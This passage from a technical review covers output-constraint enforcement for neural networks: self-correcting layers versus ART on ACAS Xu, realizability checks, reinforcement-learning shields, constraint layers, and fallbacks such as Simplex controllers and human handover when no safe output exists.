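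This efficiency depends on the "or" rules being all "below" rules or all "above" rules. Suppose road must score below air or below sea, and must also score above air or above sea. Road must then score between them, which is the betweenness condition. A specification that forbids some classes from ranking highest in small groups and others from ranking lowest can therefore be as hard to check as betweenness, even though each type of rule is easy to check alone.

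Guttmann and Maucher classified all 64 types of constraint on how three items are ordered and found that each is either efficiently solvable or NP-complete. *Dichotomy for orderings?* (2025) notes that Bodirsky and Kára later proved the same division for a much larger family, temporal constraint languages.

A search can also make use of the conflicts it has already found. If two of ten constraints contradict each other, every combination on the list contains that conflict, and a plain search finds it again each time. *Efficiently Exploring Ordering Problems through Conflict-directed Search* (2019) describes a planning method that uses each conflict it finds to generate orderings that resolve it. Leino and colleagues considered using Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, for their layer but rejected it. Calls to such a solver make it hard to use a graphics processor efficiently, and keeping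 the network's original order would have required a more complex version of the solver.

### The comparison with ART on ACAS Xu

Leino and colleagues mainly compare their method with ART (Abstraction Refinement-guided Training), which changes the network itself. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019) illustrate it in *ART* with a small network that decides whether a car should report or ignore an object picked up by its radar. The network must not ignore a stationary or approaching object in front of the car. For one approaching object, the untrained network scores "report" at 1.5 and "ignore" at 5.25, so it ignores the object and breaks the rule.

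ART feeds in the whole range of speeds and directions covered by the rule and works out limits on the two scores, because correcting individual examples would not prove that the network is safe everywhere. At first, "report" lies somewhere between −4.25 and 6.25 and "ignore" between 0.125 and 7.625. In the worst case allowed by these limits, "ignore" leads by 11.875. ART adds a penalty based on that gap to the usual training objective. If the penalty reaches zero, "report" wins for every input in the range.

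Such limits are often too loose, because the worst values of the two scores may never occur together. ART therefore splits the input range into smaller pieces and calculates tighter limits for each. In the radar example, the penalty reached zero after 11 rounds of training, with the range split into 76 pieces.

ART has no abstention output (⊥). If two rules contradicted each other, the penalty could never reach zero and training would never finish. An engineer could not tell from this alone whether the rules were incompatible or training had got stuck.

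Lin et al. and Leino et al. both used the 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 units. The original training data are not public, so Lin et al. drew 5,000 test points for each network evenly from the possible inputs and labeled them with that network's own outputs. The original networks therefore start at 100% accuracy. The table shows the layer's results beside Lin et al.'s results with and without the splitting step.

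| Networks | Method | Share made safe | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 that broke a rule | Self-correcting layer | 100% | 100% |
| 36 that broke a rule | ART with splitting | 100% | 96.10% |
| 36 that broke a rule | ART without splitting | 94.44% | 94.45% |
| 9 already safe | Self-correcting layer | 100% | 100% |
| 9 already safe | ART with splitting | 100% | 96.25% |
| 9 already safe | ART without splitting | 88.89% | 94.29% |

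Leino and colleagues report that ART loses nearly six percentage points of accuracy, based on mean accuracies of 94.4% and 94.3%. Those means match the version of ART without splitting, which did not make every network safe. The version with splitting did, and it lost slightly less than four points. The layer still does better than ART, but by less than their comparison suggests.

The layer's 100% safety figure comes from their theorem. They state that each network's constraints are satisfiable at every input, and in that case the layer always returns a safe ordering. The layer therefore never had to return ⊥ in this experiment.

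ART can handle all ten ACAS Xu rules because it accepts limits on the scores themselves, whereas the layer handles only the nine that concern the order of the scores. Training with ART took about 69 seconds per network and leaves nothing extra to run afterwards.

### Collision detection and image recognition

The collision-prediction network takes six inputs describing the two vehicles' distances, speeds and directions, and predicts one of two classes. The dataset comes with 500 constraints. Each requires the network to give the same prediction throughout a small box around a particular input.

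| Method | Constraints guaranteed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 328 of 500 | 99.9% |
| ART | 481 of 500 | 96.8% |
| Self-correcting layer | 500 of 500 | 99.9% |

ART's training converged with 19 constraints still unproved. Conflicting constraints cannot have caused this, because Leino and colleagues found that all 500 are compatible at every input. Two constraints could conflict only if their boxes overlapped and required different predictions. As in the ACAS Xu test, the layer never had to abstain. Inside a box, it only had to ensure that the prescribed class scored higher, and outside the boxes it changed nothing.

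The CIFAR-100 experiment tested larger networks, and the layer corrected violations on about 98% of inputs. The constraints require the top five classes to belong to the same group. If the network predicts an oak, for example, each of the five kinds of tree must score higher than each of the 95 other classes, which makes 475 comparisons.

This specification is long but logically simple. The predicted class belongs to exactly one group, so exactly one constraint is active, and that constraint contains no "or". All 475 arrows run from the five classes in the group to the 95 outside it, so they cannot form a cycle, and the predicted class is always a root. The form of the rules alone therefore guarantees that the layer never abstains or changes a prediction under this specification, whatever network it is attached to.

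The layer is compatible with ordinary training methods, so engineers could in principle train a network with it already attached. Leino and colleagues tried a basic version of this and saw no clear advantage over adding the layer after training. Other researchers have built guarantees into the network itself. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) describes several such methods, including a layer by Stoian and co-authors that makes artificially generated data tables follow the user's rules. These methods require retraining the network and access to its internal settings. The self-correcting layer needs only the network's scores, so it could also be added to a network whose supplier keeps those settings secret.

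### Measured running times

Leino and colleagues measured how much time the layer added to each prediction on a computer with an NVIDIA TITAN RTX graphics card.

| Experiment | Added time per input | Increase in prediction time |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 0.26 ms | less than 8-fold |
| Collision detection | 0.58 ms | less than 3-fold |
| CIFAR-100, network with about 1 million parameters | 0.77 ms | about 12-fold |
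| CIFAR-100, network with about 24 million parameters | 0.82 ms | about 6-fold |
| Artificial data | 0.27 ms | about 10-fold |

The added time is under a millisecond in every case, although it is several times as long as a small network takes to run. The two CIFAR-100 networks differ greatly in size but have almost the same added time, as the formula predicts, so the added time is a smaller fraction of the network's own running time for larger networks.

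Leino and colleagues used artificial data to test more complicated rules. They generated constraints at random and varied the number of constraints, the number of alternatives in each, and the number of classes the network distinguished. The standard setting had eight classes and four constraints with four alternatives each, which gives up to 256 combinations of alternatives. Only the number of classes had much effect on the added time. Leino and colleagues think the other two made little difference because the search usually finds a satisfiable alternative early and stops.

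The averages therefore mostly reflect cases in which the layer found a safe output quickly. Only the experiment with random constraints might have required the layer to refute a whole list and return ⊥, because random constraints can contradict each other. Leino and colleagues do not report how often that happened or how long it took.

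## Can designers make sure beforehand that a safe output always exists?

Designers can rule out forced abstention in advance by proving that every possible input has a safe output. Logicians call this property realizability. A set of constraints Φ is realizable if

∀x ∃y. Φ(x, y)

where y, as before, ranges only over logit vectors. If the constraints are realizable, a wrapper that meets the forewarning requirement never returns ⊥.

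Satisfiability is a weaker property, requiring only that some input has a safe output, or ∃x ∃y. Φ(x, y). The courier's rules are satisfiable, since books may travel by any route, but the next-day box of batteries makes them unrealizable. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) explains that a solver checking satisfiability can choose both the input and the output, whereas in a realizability problem the environment chooses the input and the system controls only the output.

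### Finding the rules that can clash

A designer can check realizability by going through combinations of constraints, even if there are infinitely many inputs. Suppose the constraints are ⟨P₁, Q₁⟩, …, ⟨P_c, Q_c⟩, where each Pᵢ is an input condition and each Qᵢ is an output condition. A set of constraints clashes if no ordering of the classes satisfies all its output conditions. The full list is realizable if and only if no input meets all the input conditions of any clashing set.

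If an input has no safe output, the constraints whose input conditions hold at that input form a clashing set. Conversely, if the input conditions of a clashing set all hold at some input, every output breaks at least one constraint in the set.

The check has two steps. The first ignores the inputs and finds the clashing sets of rules, using the same test for cycles that the self-correcting layer uses at run time. The second shows that the input conditions in each clashing set never hold together. Designers need to examine only the smallest clashing sets, which stop clashing if you remove any one rule. If the input conditions of a small set never hold together, neither do those of a larger set that contains it.

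The courier's five rules can be active in 31 combinations, and four of these are smallest clashing sets.

| Rules in the clashing set | A parcel that activates all of them |
|---|---|
| Battery, next-day | a next-day box of batteries |
| Next-day, flammable | next-day paint thinner |
| Battery, fragile, perishable | glass vials of vaccine in a battery-powered cooler |
| Fragile, flammable, perishable | the bottle of alcohol-based medicine |

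The conflict between the vaccine's rules is easy to overlook. The fragile and perishable rules together require the order air, road, sea, but the battery rule forbids putting air first.

The firm could remove the first two conflicts by limiting the next-day rule to parcels without batteries or flammable liquids. It could also refuse the other two kinds of parcel at the counter. With both changes, its rules would be realizable for the parcels it accepts, but the proof would not cover a parcel that the customer had described wrongly.

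The difficulty of the second step depends on the input conditions. The head-on rule for ACAS Xu, for example, gives a range for each of five inputs. Two such conditions can hold at the same time only if their ranges overlap for every input. Larger groups of conditions need no separate test, because if every pair of ranges for an input overlaps, the highest lower limit is no greater than the lowest upper limit, so some value lies in all the ranges.

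No algorithm can carry out the second step for every input condition that Leino and colleagues allow. For example, the condition P might be "program M stops within x steps". A computer can check this for any particular x by running M for x steps. Deciding whether any x makes it true is the halting problem, which no algorithm solves in general. A run-time wrapper avoids this problem because it only has to evaluate P at one input.

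### Regions around labelled examples

One common specification requires a classifier to be robust, meaning that small changes to a known example must not change its prediction. Suppose that example xᵢ has the label cᵢ. The constraint is

‖x − xᵢ‖ ≤ εᵢ ⟹ class cᵢ has the highest score

The input condition describes a ball of radius εᵢ around the example. As with the boxes in the collision-prediction test, these constraints conflict exactly where regions with different labels overlap. Every minimal set of conflicting constraints comes from a pair of examples with different labels, so the designer only has to check that no two balls with different labels overlap.

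Two balls overlap exactly when the distance between their centres is at most the sum of their radii. If a point lies in both, the route from one centre to the other through that point is no longer than εᵢ + εⱼ. If the centres are no further apart than that, the point that divides the line between them in the ratio εᵢ to εⱼ lies in both balls. The condition to check is therefore

‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ > εᵢ + εⱼ whenever cᵢ ≠ cⱼ

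If all the balls have the same radius, it must be less than half the smallest distance between two examples with different labels.

Whether a safe output always exists depends on how the designer measures distance. Take two examples with different labels at (0, 0) and (3, 4), which are 5 apart in a straight line. Circles of radius 2.4 around them do not meet, but circles of radius 2.5 touch at (1.5, 2), where no output is safe. If the regions are squares, as when each input may vary separately by a fixed amount, the relevant distance is the larger of the differences between the coordinates, which is 4. Squares that extend 2.4 in each direction overlap, so the squares must extend less than 2 to stay separate.

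500 examples form at most 124,750 pairs, which a computer can check quickly. The check can also expose faulty data. If the same example appears twice with different labels, the distance between the two copies is zero and no radius will work.

### When earlier advice removes the safe option

A photo classifier can treat each input separately, but in a collision-avoidance system each output affects the next input, so a choice that looks harmless now can leave no safe choice a second later.

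Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, found cases where no safe output exists for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners. ACAS Xa gives vertical advice, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", and can change it every second. It aims to keep the other aircraft from coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Nothing can prevent this if, for example, two aircraft are flying head-on at the same altitude and are already too close to manoeuvre.

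In one example, the intruder is 150 feet away horizontally and 1,000 feet above, descending at 3,000 feet per minute. The table gives "clear of conflict", so the pilot is free to climb for the next second. After that second, even the strongest descent advisory available comes too late to keep the aircraft apart. The same advisory would have worked if the system had given it at once and the pilot had responded immediately.

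A wrapper that checks only whether some advisory is safe at the current input would find a safe one at first but none a second later. To prevent this, the rules for the first input must forbid "clear of conflict", so someone has to work out that advisory's consequences beforehand and write them into the input conditions.

Such rules should keep advisories "safeable", a term that Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) define in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*. An advisory is safeable if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe. This test is more lenient than requiring an advisory to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever. ACAS X often begins with mild advice, such as "do not climb", and strengthens it only if the aircraft keep converging. Its designers therefore regarded many of the failures found by the stricter test as false alarms.

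In the 2015 study, Jeannin and colleagues compared the advisory issued at each point in the real score table with those that their model proved safe, assuming that the intruder flew in a straight line and the aircraft did not turn. They judged "clear of conflict" more leniently, accepting it if a safe advisory could follow one second later.

| Result | Pilot reacts after 3 seconds | Pilot reacts at once |
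|---|---|---|
| Points compared | 648,591,384,375 | 648,591,384,375 |
| Safe advisory issued, or none available | 97.7% | 97.6% |
| Safe advisory available but not issued | 2.3% | 2.4% |

The first group combines two very different outcomes that the study does not report separately, so the number of points with a safe advisory available is unknown. The reported figures still imply that, with a 3-second delay, the table issued a safe advisory at no more than 97.7% of the points that had one. If half of all the points had no safe advisory, that limit would be about 95%.

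These percentages are shares of grid points, not of flights. The points are closer together where encounters are more dangerous, and ACAS X would later correct some of the advisories that failed the test. Even so, the 2.3% amounts to over 15 billion points, and the study led the developers to improve the system's timing estimates.

### Shields that plan ahead

Researchers in reinforcement learning have developed shielding, a general way to write future consequences into the rules. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) places a shield either before the agent, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after the agent, where it replaces unsafe ones.

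They give the example of a car heading towards a cliff. The car must brake long before it reaches the edge, so the shield has to keep it out of every state where it can no longer stop in time.

To find these states, Alshiekh and colleagues treat safety as a game between the environment and the system. In each state, the environment chooses an input and the system replies with an action. The input and action together determine the next state. The system wins if it never enters an unsafe state. The winning region contains all the states from which the system can always win.

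A computer can find this region by starting with all the safe states and deleting any state where the environment can make a move to which every reply leads outside the set. It repeats this until no more states need to be deleted. In every remaining state, the system has at least one reply to each environment move that keeps it in the region. If the system starts there, the shield will always have a safe action. If the starting state is not in the region, the specification is unrealizable, and the designers learn this before deployment.

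The method needs a finite model of the environment that includes everything the real environment might do. It does not directly handle a robot whose position and speed can take any value in a range.

### Proper shields for continuous actions

Kim and colleagues extended the idea to continuous inputs and actions. They define a proper shield as a function

ζ: A × O × H → A, with φ(ζ(a, o, h), o, h) true for every a, o and h

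Here a is the agent's proposed action, o is its observation, h is the shield's memory of earlier steps, and φ is the safety specification. The function always returns an action, so a proper shield does not need ⊥. Before deployment, a solver checks whether every combination of o and h has a permitted action. If any combination has none, the designers must change the rules, the model of the robot or the range of inputs.

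The rules are written in linear temporal logic, which adds expressions such as "always" and "at the next step" to ordinary logic. The version used here also handles real numbers and can refer to a variable's previous value. Unrestricted use of previous values makes realizability undecidable, so the check might never finish.

The way around this is to predict the next value instead of looking back at the previous one. Suppose a robot moves along a line and must not return to a region for a fixed number of steps. Its position x is its previous position plus its previous step a. The designers can replace that statement with

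always: if x + a lies in region r, then x lies in r at the next step

for each of a finite number of regions. Kim and colleagues call the formulas that allow this rewriting the anticipation fragment, and they prove that realizability is decidable for it. The rewriting works only if the current state and action fully determine the next values that matter for safety. A gust of wind that pushed the robot into another region would break that assumption.

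They tested the method on a simulated robot that has to reach a target without a map. Its 23 lidar readings measure the distance to obstacles in different directions, and its actions set its forward speed and turning rate. One group of rules prevents collisions. Another forbids the robot from repeating a recent action in the same place, because the collision rules alone can leave it moving back and forth until time runs out.

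The two groups can conflict if the robot has recently tried every action that avoids an obstacle. A longer memory forbids more actions, and a coarser division of the actions into types makes each forbidden type broader. With a memory of 100 steps and the coarsest division, the shield ran out of permitted actions in 336 of 500 test episodes. With the same memory and the finest division, it never ran out, but the check before deployment showed that this setting was unrealizable too. Even if the test episodes were typical of later use, 500 episodes without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

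The remaining experiments used a setting that had passed the check. An agent trained without a shield reached a 98.1% success rate during training but still collided in 1.2% of episodes. A separate test compared five agents with and without shields. Each entry gives the success rate, then the collision rate.

| Agent | No shield | Collision rules | Collision and repetition rules | Both, with the smallest change to the turn |
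|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 87%, 3% | 87%, 0% | 90%, 0% | 92%, 0% |
| Expert B | 88%, 3% | 87%, 0% | 90%, 0% | 90%, 0% |
| Moderate A | 77%, 1% | 76%, 0% | 79%, 0% | 80%, 0% |
| Moderate B | 85%, 4% | 85%, 0% | 87%, 0% | 87%, 0% |
| Expert A without lidar | 22%, 78% | 40%, 0% | 47%, 1% | 69%, 1% |

The collision rules removed the collisions but hardly changed the success rates of the four agents that could use their lidar. Adding the rule against repetition let more of them reach the target. The last row still includes a few collisions because the proof covers only what the sensors report, and the robot's lidar beams can miss an obstacle that lies between them. Kim and colleagues say that more beams would prevent these collisions.

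In a second test, four simulated agents had to cross a shared space while keeping a minimum distance from each other. They had not learned to avoid collisions, and without a shield they collided in 35–49% of runs. With the shield, no run had a collision, and the success rate rose from 53–66% to 93–97%. Every agent's position was fully visible in this test, so the rules could cover every possible collision.

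The check can be too strict, rejecting a specification because of a state that the shielded robot could never reach. It also doesn't guarantee that the shield can find a permitted action quickly enough. Kim and colleagues give their optimiser a time limit, after which a simpler solver supplies any permitted action. They list computing time as an open problem.

### When the rules allow some risk

The shields above enforce rules that the system must never break. Chance can make that impossible, so designers may instead require the probability of an accident to stay below a limit. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a shield for such a rule cannot always be both safe and maximally permissive, as designers want. A shield is safe if any agent using it stays within the limit, and maximally permissive if it never interferes with an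 agent that would have stayed within the limit anyway.

Their proof uses an example with only five states. A robot is sent left or right at random, with equal probability. On either side it can take a safe path or a path that always ends in a crash, and the overall probability of a crash must not exceed one half. The robot may plan to take the dangerous path on the left only, or on the right only, because each plan leads to a crash half the time. If it plans to take the dangerous path on both sides, it will always crash, which breaks the limit.

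Suppose the robot has gone left and the agent chooses the dangerous path. The shield has no information about what the agent would have done on the right. If it blocks the action, it interferes with an agent that is dangerous only on the left. If it allows the action, it must block the dangerous path on the right to remain safe, so it interferes with an agent that is dangerous only on the right. Heck and colleagues show that a similar example exists for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. At a limit of 0, the classical shield has both properties.

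The conflict arises even though the robot can always behave safely by taking the safe path on both sides. Realizability is therefore not enough when the rule limits total risk. Safe-ordering constraints avoid the conflict because a wrapper can check each input separately. A rule such as "at most 1% of parcels may go by the wrong route" would reintroduce the conflict.

Designers can still have a shield that is as permissive as possible without becoming unsafe. In the example, one such shield allows the dangerous path on the left and blocks it on the right, while another does the opposite. Heck and colleagues prove that such a shield always exists, but someone has to choose which agents it restricts.

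### One predictor for each combination of rules

Besides using a shield to correct an agent from the outside, designers can also build the constraints into the network, as long as every input has at least one safe output. Mell, Brown and colleagues (2020) do this in *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* by using a separate predictor for each combination of constraints that can be active together.

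With two constraints, there are up to four predictors: one that obeys both, one that obeys only the first, one that obeys only the second, and one without restrictions. The final output is a weighted average of all four. Let s₁ be 0 for inputs where the first constraint is active and rise towards 1 as the input moves away from that region, and define s₂ in the same way for the second constraint. Before scaling, the weights are

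| Constraints the predictor obeys | Weight |
|---|---|
| Both | (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) |
| First only | (1 − s₁)s₂ |
| Second only | s₁(1 − s₂) |
| Neither | s₁s₂ |

Where the first constraint is active, s₁ = 0, so the last two predictors have no weight. The other two obey that constraint, and so does their average. This holds from the start of training, whatever the network has learned.

The argument works only if the permitted outputs form a convex set, so the average of any two permitted outputs must also be permitted. The rule "air must not have the highest score" does not meet this condition. Suppose two outputs score air, road and sea as (2, 3, 0) and (2, 0, 3). Both obey the rule, but their average, (2, 1.5, 1.5), gives air the highest score.

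With c constraints, there can be up to 2^c combinations. Designers can leave out any combination that no input activates, but every remaining one must have at least one permitted output. If a combination of conflicting rules can occur, its predictor would have no permitted output to choose from, so designers cannot build it. They therefore discover the conflict during design, provided they have listed the combinations correctly.

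Mell and colleagues tested the method on VerticalCAS, a simplified model of ACAS Xa with nine advisories. Under their constraints, the network must not choose an advisory that is not safeable. To obtain convex sets, they required every such advisory to have the lowest score, which is stricter than stopping it from having the highest. The nine constraints, one for each advisory, could produce 512 combinations, but 30 predictors were enough. The network still grew from 270 nodes to 2,880.

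| Previous advisory | Network | Accuracy | Advisories that were not safeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | Standard | 96.87% | 0.22% |
| Clear of conflict | Safe predictor | 96.69% | 0.00% |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Standard | 93.89% | 0.20% |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Safe predictor | 94.78% | 0.00% |

The constraints made little difference to accuracy. A map of the model's inputs shows a region where no safeable advisory exists, so the results with zero violations do not show that every input has one. Any advisory in that region would count as a violation, so the test must have left such inputs out or not counted them.

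### Layers that assume a safe output exists

Three methods published in 2026 put the constraints into a layer that corrects the network's output during training and use. Their guarantees assume that every input has a permitted output. The methods behave differently when this assumption fails, as it does with the contradictory constraints y ≤ 1 and y ≥ 3.

*HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) moves the output towards the permitted set in repeated small steps. It measures the total violation V as half the sum of the squared amounts by which the output breaks each constraint. Under certain smoothness conditions on the constraints, the gap between V and its lowest possible value shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at each step. That lowest value is zero if a permitted output exists. For the contradictory pair, V is lowest at y = 2, which breaks each constraint by 1. Forewarning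 forbids this kind of compromise, but the layer would settle on 2 and return it as if it were an ordinary output.

A violation that remains after the last step is not reliable evidence that no permitted solution exists. Goertzen and colleagues ran the method for 500 steps from each of 100 starting positions where a permitted solution did exist. Violations of the equations describing the vehicle's motion still averaged 0.0013 and reached 0.058. A remaining violation may therefore mean only that the method needs more steps.

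*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) produces an exact result for linear constraints without a long series of steps. It lists candidate points on the boundaries of the constraints, discards those that break any other constraint, and returns the one nearest to the network's original output. In the example, the candidates are 1 and 3. Each breaks one of the constraints, so both are discarded and the layer's formula does not define an output.

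In a simulated driving task, CAffNet broke no constraints, while a network trained with penalties broke 2.6% of them. The experiments were not designed to show what happens when no permitted output exists. Zhao and colleagues set the limits in a test on optimisation problems so that every input had a solution. They warn that CAffNet's guarantee does not cover errors in the model of the system or hazards missing from the constraints.

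*ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) comes closest to the self-correcting layer because it can handle rules joined by "or". It represents the permitted outputs as several sets, each defined by linear constraints, and moves an unsafe output into one of them. A second network is trained to choose a nearby set. A poor choice can make the output less useful but not unsafe, because ShardNet never selects an empty set if a non-empty one exists.

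To control a machine, ShardNet also needs a region in which every state has a command that keeps the machine inside it. Control engineers call such a region control-invariant, and it serves the same purpose as the winning region in a safety game. Chung and Kousik acknowledge that such regions are difficult to find, which limits the method to simple systems in practice. Their tests used a double integrator, a standard model of an object whose acceleration the controller sets directly.

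If the machine starts in a state from which no command leads into the region, every set of permitted commands is empty. ShardNet checks whether each set is empty before using it, so it can report this at run time, but it then has no safe command to return.

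## What should a system do when no safe output exists?

When a wrapper returns ⊥, something else, called a fallback, has to take over, because an aircraft or car keeps moving even without an instruction. Forewarning, the requirement to abstain exactly where the constraints are unsatisfiable, determines when the system needs a fallback but does not provide one.

Leino and colleagues write that aborting the computation "is not acceptable" for a real-time, unmanned system like ACAS Xu, so they correct unsafe outputs instead of only flagging them. But their layer still returns ⊥ where the constraints conflict, which leaves the software that receives it no better off than after an abort. Kim and colleagues add that complex and changing surroundings do not always offer a default safe action, so a robot whose shield finds nothing safe has no guidance on how to proceed. Their proper shields come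 with a proof that a safe action is always available, but designers who cannot obtain such a proof, or whose model of the environment is wrong, still need a fallback.

### A fixed default action

The simplest fallback is one action chosen beforehand. Whenever a parcel produces ⊥, the courier could hold it at the depot and telephone the customer. This works because holding a parcel is not one of the three routes that the rules govern. None of those routes could be a safe default, so the default must come from outside the classifier's list of classes.

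Software can also end up with a default by accident. If an autopilot treats a missing advisory as "no instruction", the aircraft continues as if it had received "clear of conflict", which may be the advice the rules forbid. The receiving program therefore needs a separate branch to handle ⊥.

A fixed action will not suit every case. Holding a parcel at the depot is fine if it contains paint thinner, but vaccines in a battery-powered cooler will spoil when the battery runs down.

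### Stopping safely

The usual default for ground vehicles is to stop. In automated driving, a "minimal risk condition" is the stable state, normally a standstill, that a car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Some risk remains, because a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that backup controllers typically perform simple halt procedures or other basic safe operations. They built backups for a small rover driving along a corridor with obstacles and for a Furuta pendulum, a motor-driven arm with a pole balanced upright on its end. The rover can stand still, but the pole falls over unless the motor keeps correcting it, so switching off doesn't help. An aircraft in flight also needs a fallback that keeps steering.

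### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture provides such a fallback. It has a complex controller that nobody has been able to verify, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches between them. *GURU* (2026) credits the design to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha and cites later uses in aircraft flight control and spacecraft.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the use of a verified fallback with two sorting programs. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly but cannot prove the same of a fast one. They run the fast program first, allow it only to rearrange the items, and set a timer. If it finishes in time, a quick check shows whether its list is in order. If the list is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the items instead. The result is always correct,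 whatever faults the fast program has.

A flight controller can check where a command would lead, though it usually can't check whether the command is correct. The Simplex rule rejects any command that might make the machine unstable and allows the rest. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

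The trusted controller only has to maintain or recover safety, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, so it doesn't have to do everything the complex one does. But it does need a safe action to take. Sha's slow program can always succeed because every list has a sorted order. If the constraints forbid all five horizontal advisories, a backup that chooses among the same five has no safe option either. It would need another kind of manoeuvre, such as a climb.

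Nesti and colleagues show how the switch works on the pendulum. A small neural network normally balances the pole. The state x consists of four numbers, the angles of the arm and the pole and the speeds at which they are changing. Before the test, the researchers estimated the region from which the simple controller can bring the pole back upright:

xᵀPx < 1

Here P is a 4 × 4 matrix, and the formula describes an ellipsoid around the balanced position. xᵀPx is near 0 when the pole is well balanced and reaches 1 at the edge of the region. At 1 the monitor switches to the simple controller. It switches back only when the value falls below 0.1, because a single threshold could make the two controllers alternate rapidly. When a strong push upset the pole and the network made the imbalance worse, the monitor switched to the simple controller, which restored the balance, and the network then resumed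 control.

The monitor also checks that the network's commands arrive within the 4-millisecond limit. The longest delay in 10,000 samples was 3.976 milliseconds. A missing command already triggers the backup, so engineers could make ⊥ trigger it in the same way.

The system must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. One bad command could move the pendulum from inside the ellipsoid to an unrecoverable state before the next check. Nesti and colleagues say that a full guarantee requires predicting the state one step ahead. They left this out because computing time was short and their ellipsoid was a cautious estimate, and the problem never arose in their experiments.

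Waiting for ⊥ would make this worse, because the wrapper returns ⊥ only once no safe output remains. Despite its name, forewarning therefore gives no advance notice. In the ACAS Xa example with the descending intruder, a backup that took over only when no safe advisory was left would act too late. The monitor therefore has to watch for the system approaching such a state and treat ⊥ as a last alarm.

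Switching early also has a drawback. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) observe in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the backup's certified region limits how freely the complex controller can act. If engineers can certify only a small part of the states from which the backup could recover, the monitor will interrupt the complex controller needlessly. The paper uses several backup controllers and works out the safe region during operation, according to the circumstances.

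### Breaking the least important rule

Designers can also rank the rules in advance. The wrapper then goes through the active rules from most to least important, keeping each one that is compatible with those already kept and dropping the others. The cycle test from the self-correcting layer can check this compatibility. The remaining rules never conflict, so the wrapper always has an output.

Suppose the courier ranks the battery rule above the next-day rule. A next-day box of batteries then goes by road or sea, and the customer gets a refund. Forewarning forbids this unless the firm writes the ranking into the rules by exempting batteries from the next-day rule.

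A ranking can still produce a bad result for an individual parcel. The bottle of medicine is fragile, flammable and perishable, and the firm might rank the three rules in that order. The first two rules together put sea first, then air, then road, so the wrapper would drop the perishables rule and send the medicine by sea, where it would spoil. Holding it in a cold store might be better. A strict ranking also treats one breach of a high rule as worse than any number of breaches of lower rules.

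Alternatively, the system can add a weighted penalty for each constraint an output breaches and choose the output with the lowest total, but somebody has to set the weights. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) shows how awkward this is for a single constraint applied during training. In its simulation, a program uses a résumé score to predict the ability of job applicants from two groups, with most abilities between −3 and 3. Standard training overestimated one group relative to the other by 0.67 on average. Reducing that gap to 0.1 took a penalty weight of about 4.9. Half that weight left the gap well above 0.1, and double the weight made the predictions less accurate than necessary.

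The researchers could find the right weight because they could generate fresh data as often as they liked, which a user with one dataset cannot do. Thomas and colleagues argue that people can more easily state the largest gap they will accept than the right weight, because the gap is in units they understand.

### Handing the case to a person

A person who takes over when a model abstains can consider circumstances that the designers never wrote down, and may have the authority to waive a rule. Evaluations of such handovers usually assume that people who are told that the model abstained decide as they would without it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states.

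Each clinician read nine cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, which could be caused by any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. For each patient, the clinician chose among three treatments, one for each cause. The first three cases came without AI. In the other six, 125 clinicians saw an AI score for every cause, even when the score was wrong. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong scores and a few correct ones. These clinicians first had to confirm that the message expressed no opinion about the patient.

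The results below cover only the causes for which the AI's score was wrong or the researchers would have withheld it.

| | No AI | AI score shown | AI score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores brought unnecessary treatment back to its normal level, but clinicians still missed 42% of needed treatments, about as many as when they saw the misleading scores. Overall accuracy fell from 62% to 55%, which could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians read the message as a sign that the disease was absent, or thought more readily of the causes still displayed. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians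 who had never used such a tool and by only 2 among those who had. The experienced group also contained more physicians and older people, so experience may not explain the difference.

An earlier experiment gave a more favourable result. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. The model had deferred on all 80 photographs, and the researchers chose them so that its best guess was right half the time. Participants were right 58.4% of the time when told nothing about the model and 61.9% when told only that it had deferred. The researchers think that knowing about the deferral made people concentrate harder. Showing the model's guess reduced accuracy. On photographs that the model had misjudged, people who saw its guess but were not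 told it had deferred were right 41.9% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

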